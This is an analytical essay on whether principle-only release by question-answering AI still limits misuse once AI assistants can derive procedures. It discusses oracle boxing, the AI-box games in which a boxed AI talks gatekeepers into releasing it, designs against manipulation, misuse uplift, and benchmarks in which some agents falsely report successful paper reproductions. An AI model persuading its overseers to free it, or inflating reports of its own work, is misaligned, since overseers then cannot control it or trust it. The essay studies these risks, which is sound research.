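# Whether releasing only scientific principles still restricts anything once AI assistants can work out the procedures

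## Principles, procedures and the work between them

An answerer, called an oracle AI in the research literature, is a hypothetical superintelligent system that acts only by answering questions. It has no robot arms or network connection, and its advocates think it would be safer to build than a machine that acts directly in the world. The usual worry is that it might deceive or manipulate the people who read its answers. Even if it never did, someone could ask it how to do something terrible and get a correct answer.

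One proposed remedy is principle-only release, in which the answerer would explain how and why things work but leave out the instructions for making them work. A person with bad intentions would then still need skilled engineers to spend a good deal of time turning the explanation into anything usable. That protection depends on engineers being scarce, and AI assistants, the general-purpose language models people now use for technical work, may be making engineering skill less scarce.

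### Why anyone wanted a machine that only answers

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, compares an AI that only answers questions with two more worrying designs: the "genie", which carries out its owner's wishes, and the "sovereign", which pursues its own goals. Part of the case for the answering system is that, sealed in a box without manipulators, it cannot escape by any route that needs a factory or a limb. Crude physical barriers work well here because a very clever system may find a flaw in an elaborate electronic lock but not in a thick wall.

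Libertarians, communists and Kantians who each set out to build a safe autonomous AI would have to give it most of their values, so they would end up with different machines. If they built a safe answerer instead, they would all specify that it stays in the box and answers accurately. The paper uses Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest complete description of a thing) to suggest that the answerer is many orders of magnitude easier to specify, though it adds that the figure need not be taken too literally.

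The drawback of this argument is that a specification acceptable to people with opposite aims contains nothing about aims, so a correct answer to a poisoner satisfies it as well as a correct answer to a doctor. The paper briefly concedes that owners could use an answerer destructively and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves, but it focuses on the machine's own motives.

Most of the technical work has understandably stayed there too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a series of informal games and talked three of five gatekeepers into letting him out, although each stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from the same fear, that even a perfectly sealed question-answering AI affects the world through what people read, and offers two designs.

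In their "counterfactual oracle", the system hides a small random share of the answers from everyone. An automatic checker then waits to see what really happens and scores the hidden answer against it. On every other occasion the answerer shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where S scores the output o against the true value F, and I_E is 1 when the answer stayed hidden and 0 when it did not. Manipulating a reader never pays, because in every case that pays there is no reader. The other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", may choose only from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, which in the extreme case means yes or no.

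Both designs deal with an answerer that has a motive to escape, and neither helps much against a user who wants a weapon. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded for accuracy, which is what that user wants. The low-bandwidth design helps more, though largely unintentionally, because a cap on length would block a long set of instructions. It would also let a short principle through. And the operators would set the cap by estimating how long a message must be to enable an escape, which has no obvious connection with how long it must be to help a poisoner.

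*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom separates data hazards, where the danger lies in specifics such as a weapon blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates the risk even without a detailed specification. Releasing only principles in effect assumes that data hazards are the ones worth worrying about. Bostrom's description of idea hazards gives reason to doubt that assumption, because the general idea may be enough for "a suitably prepared developer" to work out the rest.

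Bostrom adds that knowing something is possible makes it more likely that somebody will try to do it. He also notes that an adversary has countless ways to do harm to search through, so pointing to a potent one helps him even if the facts are already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An AI assistant that states a principle and visibly stops short of the procedure would both show that something is possible and draw attention to it, and stopping short might itself signal that the procedure is worth having. Bostrom is offering a typology, however, and says he is not trying to determine how common or serious the harms are.

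### A heat pump, from principle to build sheet

The words "principle" and "procedure" are easy to use loosely, so it helps to follow one harmless machine the whole way.

A fluid takes in heat when it evaporates and gives out heat when it condenses, and its pressure sets the temperature at which either happens. So a machine can move heat from a cold garden into a warm house by evaporating a fluid at low pressure outdoors, compressing the vapour, and letting it condense at high pressure indoors. Thermodynamics limits the heat delivered per unit of work to T_hot / (T_hot − T_cold), with temperatures in kelvin. For outside air at 0 °C and heating water at 35 °C, the limit is 308/35, or about 8.8.

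This is a principle, a general statement of how or why something works. It doesn't include the steps for doing it, so it isn't enough on its own to heat a house.

Suppose the house needs 8 kilowatts on a cold day and a real machine achieves a ratio of 4, less than half the ceiling. The compressor then draws 2 kilowatts, and the outdoor unit must take the other 6 from the air. If the air leaves 5 degrees colder than it arrived, the fan has to move about one cubic metre of it every second, which roughly determines the fan's size and makes noise a concern. The outdoor coil will run below freezing, so frost from damp air will build up and block the airflow unless the machine has some way of melting it. A designer who had only the principle would probably learn about frost when the first prototype iced up. All of this is derivation, the engineering work that turns a principle into a procedure.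 Some of it is arithmetic and some is looking things up, but a lot of it is building something, watching it fail and finding out why.

The end result is a build sheet that lists the parts by number, the pipe lengths, the order for brazing the joints, how long to run the vacuum pump, how many grams of refrigerant to add and the controller settings. The build sheet is a procedure, which means its instructions are complete enough for a competent person or machine to carry out. A fitter can follow it without having seen the formula with the two temperatures.

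That definition depends heavily on what "competent" means. A build sheet for a refrigeration engineer might run to two pages, while one for an accountant would have to start with how to hold the torch. Given only the principle, the engineer may need nothing more than a parts catalogue and a few weeks. So the line between principle and procedure depends partly on the text and partly on what the reader can supply, and a publisher deciding what to withhold has to guess what readers can work out for themselves.

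### When derivation was expensive

For most of the twentieth century, that guess was not very hard to make, at least for large and dangerous technologies. Few people could derive the procedures, they were costly to hire, and governments knew roughly where they worked.

The United States government tried something close to principle-only release in August 1945, just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, by publishing the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the foreword that the report contained all the scientific information that could then be released without harming national security. He warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

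Looking back in 1962 on the decision to publish his report, Smyth wrote in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that scientists had known the basic principles before the American project began in 1940. In his view, the great disclosure was Hiroshima, which showed that a bomb could be made. After that, any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one, and secrecy could affect only when. His report was not a blueprint. Among other things, it left out a measured quantity that had been a nasty surprise to the project's own engineers and had nearly kept an entire production plant from running.

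Smyth thought it impossible to estimate how long the omissions delayed other countries, but wrote that continued secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or even a year or two. He was defending a publication with his own name on it, so one would expect him to play down its importance to other countries' programmes. But he had a decent comparison in the hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union built very quickly even though the United States released no official information about it. According to Smyth, the obstacle for every country was the enormous engineering and industrial effort required.

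### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to see how much of that effort it took to design a bomb on paper. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about an unspecified "Nth" country. Livermore wanted to know whether such a country could produce a design without access to secrets.

The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group, has collected the records that government censors have released. Livermore asked two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible" weapon design with a militarily significant yield. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use the open literature, unclassified technical help and the laboratory's computers. The managers kept them apart from the weapons staff and allowed them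 to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reaction could give away an answer.

The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it ran part-time from the spring of 1964 to April 1967 and took about three person-years. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a draft final report in December 1966, which apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from. The team believed it had derived a procedure, in the sense used above.

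Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks the popular claim that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge designed a working atom bomb is unwarranted and possibly misleading. That claim appears in the summary line to Stober (2003), *No Experience Necessary*. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, read the uncensored parts of the official critique by two Livermore scientists. They reported that the laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the postdocs did not have, disagreed with two of the postdocs' numbers, and they considered the postdocs' confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Censors have blacked out most of the rest of the critique, including its major conclusions. Wellerstein's hunch is that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most.

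The main evidence that the design would have worked comes from James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the summary report. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told the two of them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein rightly finds that phrase fairly empty. He also wrote that nothing in the summary report implied that anyone except the postdocs expected the design to work, but the briefing records that the National Security Archive has since published are some evidence that others did. In them, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success, and a State Department notice calls the design workable. The laboratory probably believed that the device would have exploded, though nobody without a clearance can say how well.

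The "hypothetical test" of April 1967 took place on paper. No one made the nuclear material, machined a part or assembled anything, so the stages where tacit knowledge (the know-how that people seldom write down) counts for a great deal went untested. Three people did the derivation, but the rest of the programme would have needed a country's resources. According to an appendix to the report, a typical plant for producing the material would cost about 60 million dollars, plus about 10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people.

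The three person-years overstate the time a less ambitious designer would have needed. The team picked the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because it was the more appealing problem, and acknowledged that they could have finished a design of the other type much sooner. The official critics remarked that the Nth Country's administration might care less about scientific appeal than about quick results. Less able physicists, however, would probably have needed longer. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could draw on twenty years of published work on explosives and nuclear physics, which is much more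 than a bare principle.

### Measuring the same thing with AI assistants

The Nth Country Experiment tested one team on one task, once. Livermore ran no comparison team with a finished procedure and none without access to the published literature, so we can't tell how much the literature contributed and how much three very good physicists would have managed without it.

A randomised controlled trial is designed to avoid that problem. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give one an AI assistant and the other only the internet, and set both the same task. Because assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the assistant caused it. The assistant group's improvement over the internet group is called uplift. If 20% of the internet group and 30% of the assistant group finished the task (invented figures), the uplift would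 be 10 percentage points. Uplift is a slightly indirect measure here because it compares two kinds of help, whereas the effect of releasing only principles depends on the gap between having a procedure and having to derive one. Still, an assistant that derives procedures well should produce uplift on tasks where derivation is the hard part.

Many such trials recruit novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field tested. Dobson and Selden were trained in physics but were novices at weapon design, and much of the confusion about their experiment comes from failing to distinguish the two. It also matters which assistant people have. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. It can't do either once people have downloaded copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

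In 1964 a government could fairly easily find first-rate physicists to do three person-years of work, but a lone individual could not. Keeping the procedure secret therefore restricted roughly those people who could not get such work done. If an AI assistant can do the same work for almost anyone who asks, for the price of a subscription, how much does that secrecy still restrict?

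## The argument that cheap derivation removes the restriction

The case against principle-only release is short enough to write out as a list.

1. The answerer publishes the principle, so anyone can read it.
2. AI assistants can derive a working procedure from the principle.
3. The people who would misuse the procedure can use such assistants.
4. So withholding the procedure changes little.

The policy makes line 1 true. Lines 2 and 3 are claims about the world, and either could be true without the other. Assistants might be excellent at engineering but refuse dangerous work, or they might help anyone who asks but get the engineering wrong. Line 4 follows only loosely, because "little" is vague without a number.

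Nobody seems to have published this argument about question-answering AI. Most writers on such systems have worried about the machine's motives, and most writers on misuse about what an assistant will tell people directly. But several of them have made parts of the argument for other purposes.

### Where the premises come from

The part about readers comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. Their answer depends partly on "counterfactual possession", or whether the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway. It also depends on "absorption and application capacity", or whether he can understand what he reads and put it to use. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are no use to him without a large investment and a lot of complementary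 knowledge. Principle-only release tries to keep publications in the second group.

A publication therefore most helps people in a middle band of ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this band the "Goldilocks zone". It varies with the kind of knowledge. A deep scientific insight helps very able people who fell just short of finding it themselves, whereas computer code helps much less able people, since the able ones could rebuild it from the scientific paper. So a researcher who publishes the paper but withholds the code restricts only those who could run the code but couldn't write it. Shevlane and Dafoe had human ability in mind. If an AI assistant can write the code for anyone who has the paper, withholding the code restricts hardly anyone.

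People have made roughly this argument before, in a case where humans rather than AI did the engineering. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the trained weights of its larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile.

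Shevlane and Dafoe did not think this settles the matter. Some governments can probably rebuild almost anything, but Shevlane and Dafoe think one should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable. This is a good reply as long as most wrongdoers have no access to engineers, but cheap assistants would change that.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which readers have plenty of access to capable AI. Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services that perform tasks, eventually including the development of new services, and he doubts that it will be a single mind with goals. One of his examples is engineering design, which he argues superintelligent-level systems could provide safely, without becoming agents with plans of their own. In that world, a person who has read the answerer's principle can take it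 to a design service and ask for a build sheet. Drexler lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks, but his main subject is how AI will develop and what form it will take.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the best-known statement of the premise about who can use assistants in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He suspects that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so are negatively correlated, because someone with the ability probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. An assistant could break that correlation, because "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". *Adolescence* discusses assistants that people question directly and doesn't mention an answerer. But if average people can rent an AI with a virologist's expertise, they can presumably also rent one with the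 expertise of an engineer.

*No More, No Less* (2026) concedes that dangerous information already exists elsewhere, but argues that the risk comes from models that can explain it step by step to people who lack the education to follow it otherwise. It also says there are more than a billion daily users, so even a very small risk per conversation could add up.

Access to an AI assistant may not be enough. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, points out that assistants help people who know what to ask for. Its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a specialist database and understood very little of the results. An assistant could have explained the terms, but she thought that piecing together enough information to use would still be exhausting. She expects this obstacle to shrink as AI agents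 learn to run the specialist tools themselves.

It also reports that American universities produce nearly 10,000 biological and biomedical PhDs a year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is decent evidence that few skilled people want to attack anyone, but weaker evidence about the unskilled, who are the people Amodei is worried about. The rarity of attacks also gives no particular reason to withhold the full procedure, because if hardly anybody wants to do harm, publishing it would do little harm.

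Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, would probably object to the list at line 1. He argues that any deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, much of modern biology, and nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. He doesn't distinguish principles from procedures, but if he is right, the more valuable a principle is, the more harm people can probably do with it, and a publisher who worries only about procedures has already released the important part, the principles.

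### A theorem about public advice

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proving this argument. It studies an AI that gives advice in public without knowing who will read it. A defender and an attacker play a single zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both know the payoffs but have limited computing power, so neither can necessarily work out the best way to play. The AI can, and its goal is to help the defender without helping the attacker.

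Publishing the best defence but withholding the best attack does little to keep the attack secret, because an attacker can quickly work it out from the defence. Working out the best attack from scratch is "P-hard", which means, roughly, that computer scientists don't expect splitting the work among many processors to speed it up much. Once the attacker has seen the best defence, he only has to find which of his moves do equally well against it and solve a set of linear equations, and that calculation can be split among processors very effectively.

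Mattsson and colleagues conclude that if an AI gives the defender and the attacker the same advice, and that advice lets the defender find her best strategy in every game, then it also lets the attacker find his in every game. This assumes that the attacker can solve such equations and is at least as good at computing as the defender. The result covers "generic" games, which exclude some rare ties. The AI could still keep the attacker ignorant by saying nothing, or help only the defender by advising her privately.

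This has the same form as the argument about principles. The AI publishes one piece of knowledge and holds back another, but the reader can easily compute what it held back. However, the theorem doesn't apply directly to an answerer. A best defence is a complete strategy for a game, which is more like a procedure than a principle, and the attacker has nothing to build once he has done the calculations. A publisher might also accept being less helpful than it could be.

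In the same paper's second model, the players lack information instead of computing power, and the AI knows the true state of the world. In some of these games, the AI can give the defender full help and the attacker none by revealing part of the truth, although revealing all of it would fail. So a careful choice of what to publish can sometimes restrict an attacker, but only if it withholds something he can't work out. Leaving out the instructions doesn't guarantee that.

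### The withholding ratio

A very simple model makes "changes little" more precise. Let d be the chance that someone who has only the principle derives a correct procedure. Let e be the chance that someone who has a correct procedure carries it out successfully. A person with the procedure succeeds with probability e. A person with only the principle has to derive the procedure and then carry it out, so the chance is d × e. Call the first chance divided by the second the withholding ratio:

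withholding ratio = e / (d × e) = 1/d

A ratio of 20 means that withholding the procedure makes success twenty times less likely. A ratio of 1 means that withholding achieves nothing.

Suppose e is 0.1, so one person in ten who has the build sheet ends up with a working machine. Suppose also that d is 0.05 for people working alone and 0.8 for people with a good assistant. These numbers are invented.

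| | Working alone | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deriving the procedure (d) | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Success with the procedure (e) | 10% | 10% |
| Success with only the principle (d × e) | 0.5% | 8% |
| Withholding ratio (1/d) | 20 | 1.25 |

If a thousand people try, publishing the procedure leads to 100 successes, with or without AI assistants. Publishing only the principle leads to 5 successes without assistants and 80 with them. So assistants reduce the number of successes prevented by the restriction from 95 to 20, although they make the procedure no easier to carry out.

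The difficulty of practical work lowers the risk from publishing the procedure and the risk from publishing the principle by the same factor, so e cancels in the formula. People very often cite this difficulty in reply to worries about AI and weapons. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes specialised expertise and tacit knowledge as historically one of the main safeguards against catastrophic misuse. That may well be right, and it is a good reason to think the total risk is lower. If e were 0.001, a thousand people with the procedure would produce one success on average, and a thousand with the principle and an assistant would produce 0.8. Both policies would be fairly safe, and withholding the procedure would hardly matter.

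Nuclear weapons are a rough example. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that one way of making a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the published remarks prompted at least two people to come up with plausible designs of their own. Taylor had released even less than a principle. Nobody is known to have built either design, probably because the nuclear material is so hard to get. In the model's terms, d turned out higher than Taylor would have liked and e stayed close to zero, so the protection came mostly from control of the material rather than from his discretion.

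The cancelling is exact for one person but not for a group whose members differ in ability. Suppose a group has ten experts, each with d = 0.9 and e = 0.5, and a thousand unskilled people, each with d = 0.01 and e = 0.02. If all of them have the procedure, the expected successes are 5 from the experts and 20 from the rest. If they have only the principle, these fall to 4.5 and 0.2, so the ratio for the whole group is about 5. An assistant that raises the unskilled people's d to 0.8 would raise their expected successes from the principle to 16 and lower the ratio to about 1.2.

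The experts' results hardly change, because withholding procedures never did much to stop them. It did work on unskilled people, whose ability to derive the procedures changes most with an assistant. Amodei's point about motive therefore matters more than the averages suggest, since he thinks the people with bad intentions are mostly unskilled.

### Where the model may be wrong

A procedure derived with an assistant may be harder to carry out than one written by the answerer, but the formula assumes the two are equally easy. An ordinary engineer's build sheet for the heat pump calls for brazed joints, which take practice. A superintelligent designer might find a layout that needs no brazing, which an accountant could put together. Suppose the answerer's procedure has an e of 0.3 and the assistant's version has an e of 0.1. With d at 0.8, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.08, or 3.75, compared with 1.25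 under the simple formula. This difference seems to be the best reason for an answerer to withhold procedures even when assistants are good engineers, because its procedures would be better than any they could supply.

Assistants can also raise e. Amodei's main fear is an assistant that works with a person for weeks or months and helps when things go wrong, as technical support does. If it helps equally with both kinds of procedure, the ratio stays the same but the total risk rises. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) goes further and argues that the distinctive danger is a single automated system that combines knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical execution. It still recommends "proportionate controls on releasing exceptionally dangerous procedural information". The recommendation makes sense if an automated laboratory is better at following a dangerous procedure than at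 inventing one.

The argument is also doubtful for principles far from known science. The Livermore physicists had a published literature to draw on, and today's assistants have a much larger one, but a superintelligent answerer might state a principle in a field with no literature. Deriving a procedure would then depend on quantities that nobody has measured, and a language model cannot measure them by thinking. Shevlane and Dafoe call an extreme version of this the "Einstein case", in which only a handful of scientists could have produced the knowledge, so nearly everyone who can use it gains from its publication.

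So d could be low for exactly the principles that only an answerer could supply, but it probably wouldn't stay low. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication without code or practical tools often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply. Scientists would measure the missing quantities for legitimate reasons, and assistants would then have them too.

Errors are a further problem, because a wrong procedure can look just like a right one. In 1954 the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons, but the test produced 15. They were among the best in the world at this kind of derivation, but they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes in part of the fuel would stay inert, and they didn't discover the error until the test.

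Errors matter less when people can easily test their work. Suppose an assistant gets a procedure right one time in twenty, so d is 0.05, and a user asks for twenty independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a quick and harmless test can identify the right one, the effective ratio drops from 20 to about 1.6. If each test takes a month and a roomful of equipment, the ratio stays much closer to 20. Attempts by the same assistant are far from independent, because it tends to repeat its mistakes, so twenty attempts are less likely to include a right one than the formula suggests.

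The system that supplies the principles might also test the procedures people derive from them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a question-answering system with two parts. A world model produces explanatory theories and estimates how probable they are, and an "inference machine" estimates the probability that a candidate answer to any question is right. The theories are principles, but users could also ask the inference machine to estimate how likely a proposed design is to work, which would give them the feedback they lack. A policy of releasing only principles would therefore have to limit what people can ask the inference machine. Otherwise, they could use the same system to derive the procedures, without another assistant.

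The ratio also leaves out time. Smyth thought that secrecy about the atomic bomb could delay a large industrial country but not stop it. For such a country, the withholding ratio would be close to 1 over ten years but might be very large over the first six months. So the ratio is meaningful only for a stated period. Delay is useful if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence, and it may also make an attacker give up. Amodei concedes that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have, although he calls this "very flimsy protection".

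Assistants both raise d and shorten the delay. Nielsen's 2025 essay cites AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that lays out computer chips in hours, where human engineers need weeks or months. If most derivation speeds up similarly, a policy that once caused a year's delay may cause a delay of only an afternoon.

### The experiment that would measure it

The ideal experiment would vary the text and the assistant separately. Researchers would randomly divide participants into four groups. Two groups would get the procedure and two would get only the principle, and in each pair one group would have an AI assistant and the other would not. Everybody would have the ordinary internet and the same deadline. With invented results, and an assistant that raises both d and e, it might come out like this:

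| | Success with the procedure | Success with only the principle | Withholding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Assistant | 20% | 16% | 1.25 |

Comparing the two columns shows what withholding achieves, and comparing the two rows shows how much assistants have taken away from it.

An ordinary uplift trial varies only whether participants have the assistant. They all start from the same material, usually whatever is on the internet, which may be more than a principle and less than a full procedure. Suppose such a trial finds that the assistant doubled the success rate. (Amodei says that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to perhaps a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas.) The same doubling could come with different changes in the withholding ratio. If the assistant raised d from 0.05 to 0.1, the ratio fell from 20 to 10. If it left d at 0.05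 and doubled e, the ratio is still 20. If it raised d from 0.5 to 1, the ratio fell from 2 to 1 and withholding is now useless.

A trial that finds no uplift is just as hard to interpret. Participants who start with a complete written procedure have nothing to derive, so an assistant that is very good at deriving procedures but can't help with hands-on work would show no effect. In a laboratory trial where almost nobody succeeds, e is so low that all four groups would score near zero and the ratio would be impossible to estimate.

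Even with a reasonable success rate, the four-group experiment would have to be very large. By the usual statistical conventions, it would need about 1,400 people in each group to reliably distinguish 16% from 20%, and about 3,200 to distinguish 8% from 10%.

A cheaper plan is to measure d directly by having experts grade the procedures that participants write, without anyone carrying them out. A few dozen participants would be enough to show a rise from 0.05 to 0.8 clearly. However, experts can disagree about a design that nobody builds, as they did about the one from Livermore. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a harmless task that they can test, based on a recent discovery whose working method is not yet online. That discovery would still be the work of human scientists, though, and may be easier for assistants to build on than a principle from a superintelligent answerer.

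## AI agents rebuilding machine-learning methods from written descriptions

Machine-learning research offers a harmless substitute for the missing experiment. A machine-learning paper usually describes a new way of training or running a model and reports how well it worked, for instance as the share of test images the model labelled correctly. Some researchers also release their code, data and trained model, while others release little beyond the paper. As a result, the field has unintentionally published some discoveries as something like procedures and others in a form closer to principles.

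Researchers can give a paper to an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer and works by itself for hours, and see whether it reproduces the published result. Anyone can check the attempt by running the code and comparing the numbers. The task involves almost no hands-on work, because an agent that has written correct code only has to run it. Success without the original code therefore depends mostly on working out the procedure from the paper.

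Besides the principle, a machine-learning paper normally gives equations, many of the settings and a table of results to aim for, so it may contain most of the procedure. An agent that can rebuild a method from a paper might therefore still fail if given only a one-paragraph principle. One that fails even with the paper would probably do no better with the principle alone.

### A hundred papers and whatever their authors released

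In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to comparing the two kinds of release. They sorted 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field, by what had been made public. For 34 papers, the code, data and trained weights were all available, so an agent only had to run them. Another 33 lacked the weights, and the agent had to train the model itself. The remaining 33 had public data but no code, so the agent had to implement the method from its description.

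For each paper, the team chose one target number in advance, taken from the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's main claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy on an image-recognition test. The agent received the paper's source files, links to whatever the authors had released, and up to 96 hours on a powerful graphics processor. It had to install the software and fix whatever broke.

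Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audited each run from its logs and output files and traced every reported number to the computation that produced it. It scored runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counted as a reproduction. An agent that copied the target from the paper or typed it into the code scored zero. Human graders also scored the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and they agreed fairly well with the auditor about which papers the agents had reproduced (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

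Four agents each attempted every paper once. Three ran on open-weight models, which usually perform worse than the best closed ones, and the fourth ran on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% | 12% |

The four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, but Muse Spark reproduced one more of the papers that had no code.

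Dividing 41 by 15 gives a withholding ratio of about 2.7, which would put d, the chance of deriving the procedure, near 0.37. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, the ratio is 3.4. Neither ratio is very reliable, because no agent tried the same paper both with and without its code, and papers released without code may have harder methods or less careful descriptions. The counts are also small, so the 95% interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ratio runs from about 1.2 to 9.

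The 41% is also a problematic comparison, because it comes from papers whose finished models were released along with the code. The 27% may be fairer to compare with the 15%, since it comes from papers where the agent had the code but still had to do the training. The 27% is only 1.8 times as high as the 15%. The agents may also have seen some of the released code in their own training, which would make withholding code look more effective than it is. However, a policy of releasing only principles would leave out much of what these papers contain, so it should restrict agents more than these ratios suggest.

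Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost. A stronger agent should do better both with and without code, so it isn't obvious how the ratio of success with code to success without it would change. But agents may already be close to 100% success when the code is in good order. In CORE-Bench, an older test, agents rerun released code that the test's designers already know works, and Salunkhe and colleagues say recent models have effectively saturated it. Once agents nearly always succeed with the code, further progress has to come from papers without it, which lowers the ratio.

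PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025) covered only harder tasks. Agents had to replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference without the original code, and a language model graded their work against detailed checklists that the papers' authors had helped write. PaperBench is now mostly of historical interest because its first results came from models such as o1 and Claude 3.5. It also couldn't show what effect withholding the code had, because no agents were given the code for comparison.

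Human researchers have done much better than 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long effort by Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that 162 of 255 papers (64%) were reproducible without the authors' code, though those papers were older and the rules were different. If the comparison is even roughly fair, these agents are still poor substitutes for a good researcher, but they are very cheap. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, counting failures.

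### Giving up early and failing to check

The agents did not fail for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance. On the 12 papers with the largest allowances, the four agents together used about 6% of the time available, and one of their 48 attempts succeeded.

The most common error was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents did this in 63 of the 400 attempts, and 38 of those were on papers without code. The successful agents tended to rebuild one component, compare it with a figure from the paper, and only then start the compute-heavy run. The two stronger agents made the error less often than the two weaker ones, so it may largely disappear as models improve.

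That remedy requires published results to check against, and a policy of releasing only principles might well withhold those too. An agent given only a principle could write and run code without knowing whether a correct version would have done twice as well. The lack of published results might hinder a careful agent more than the lack of written steps.

The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the auditor confirmed 27. This makes it harder to buy twenty cheap attempts and keep the one that works. The price of $66 per success applies only if the buyer can recognise a success, which in this study required a second model, a target number and a set of rules against cheating.

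### Changing the description while the task stays the same

A cleaner design keeps the task fixed and varies how much help the agent gets. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They deleted between one and five functions (self-contained blocks of a program) from the working code of published papers. The agent had to write the missing functions from the paper's description and run the experiment. The best pass rate was 36.5% with one function missing and 9.6% with two. With five missing, most models scored near zero.

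This is roughly what one would expect if the chances multiply. If an agent has a 36.5% chance of rebuilding each function, and the functions are independent, it has a 13% chance of rebuilding two and well under a 1% chance of rebuilding five. The measured 9.6% is a little below the 13% estimate. But an agent with a 90% chance on each function would rebuild all five 59% of the time. Withholding a procedure with many parts can therefore look very effective until assistants become fairly reliable at each part, and then the protection can disappear quickly. Kim and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones.

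A similar effect probably explains the very low scores on *EXP-Bench* (2025), a set of 461 tasks from 51 influential papers. The agent gets a research question, a high-level description of the method and some starter code, but not the paper. It has to design the experiment, implement it, run it and draw a conclusion, which is closer to starting from a principle than working from the paper would be. In the version published in 2026, Kon and colleagues reported scores of 20–35% on individual aspects, such as the design or the correctness of the code, but only 0.5% of attempts produced a complete experiment that ran. Nobody seems to have published newer scores for this benchmark either.

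Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether an AI agent could reproduce improvements in model training when given different kinds of description. Volunteers had been competing to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. In about a year, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 in a series of 21 records. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the program behind one record and asked it to match the next. The agent received either no hint or a description of the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), ordinary prose or a short paper.

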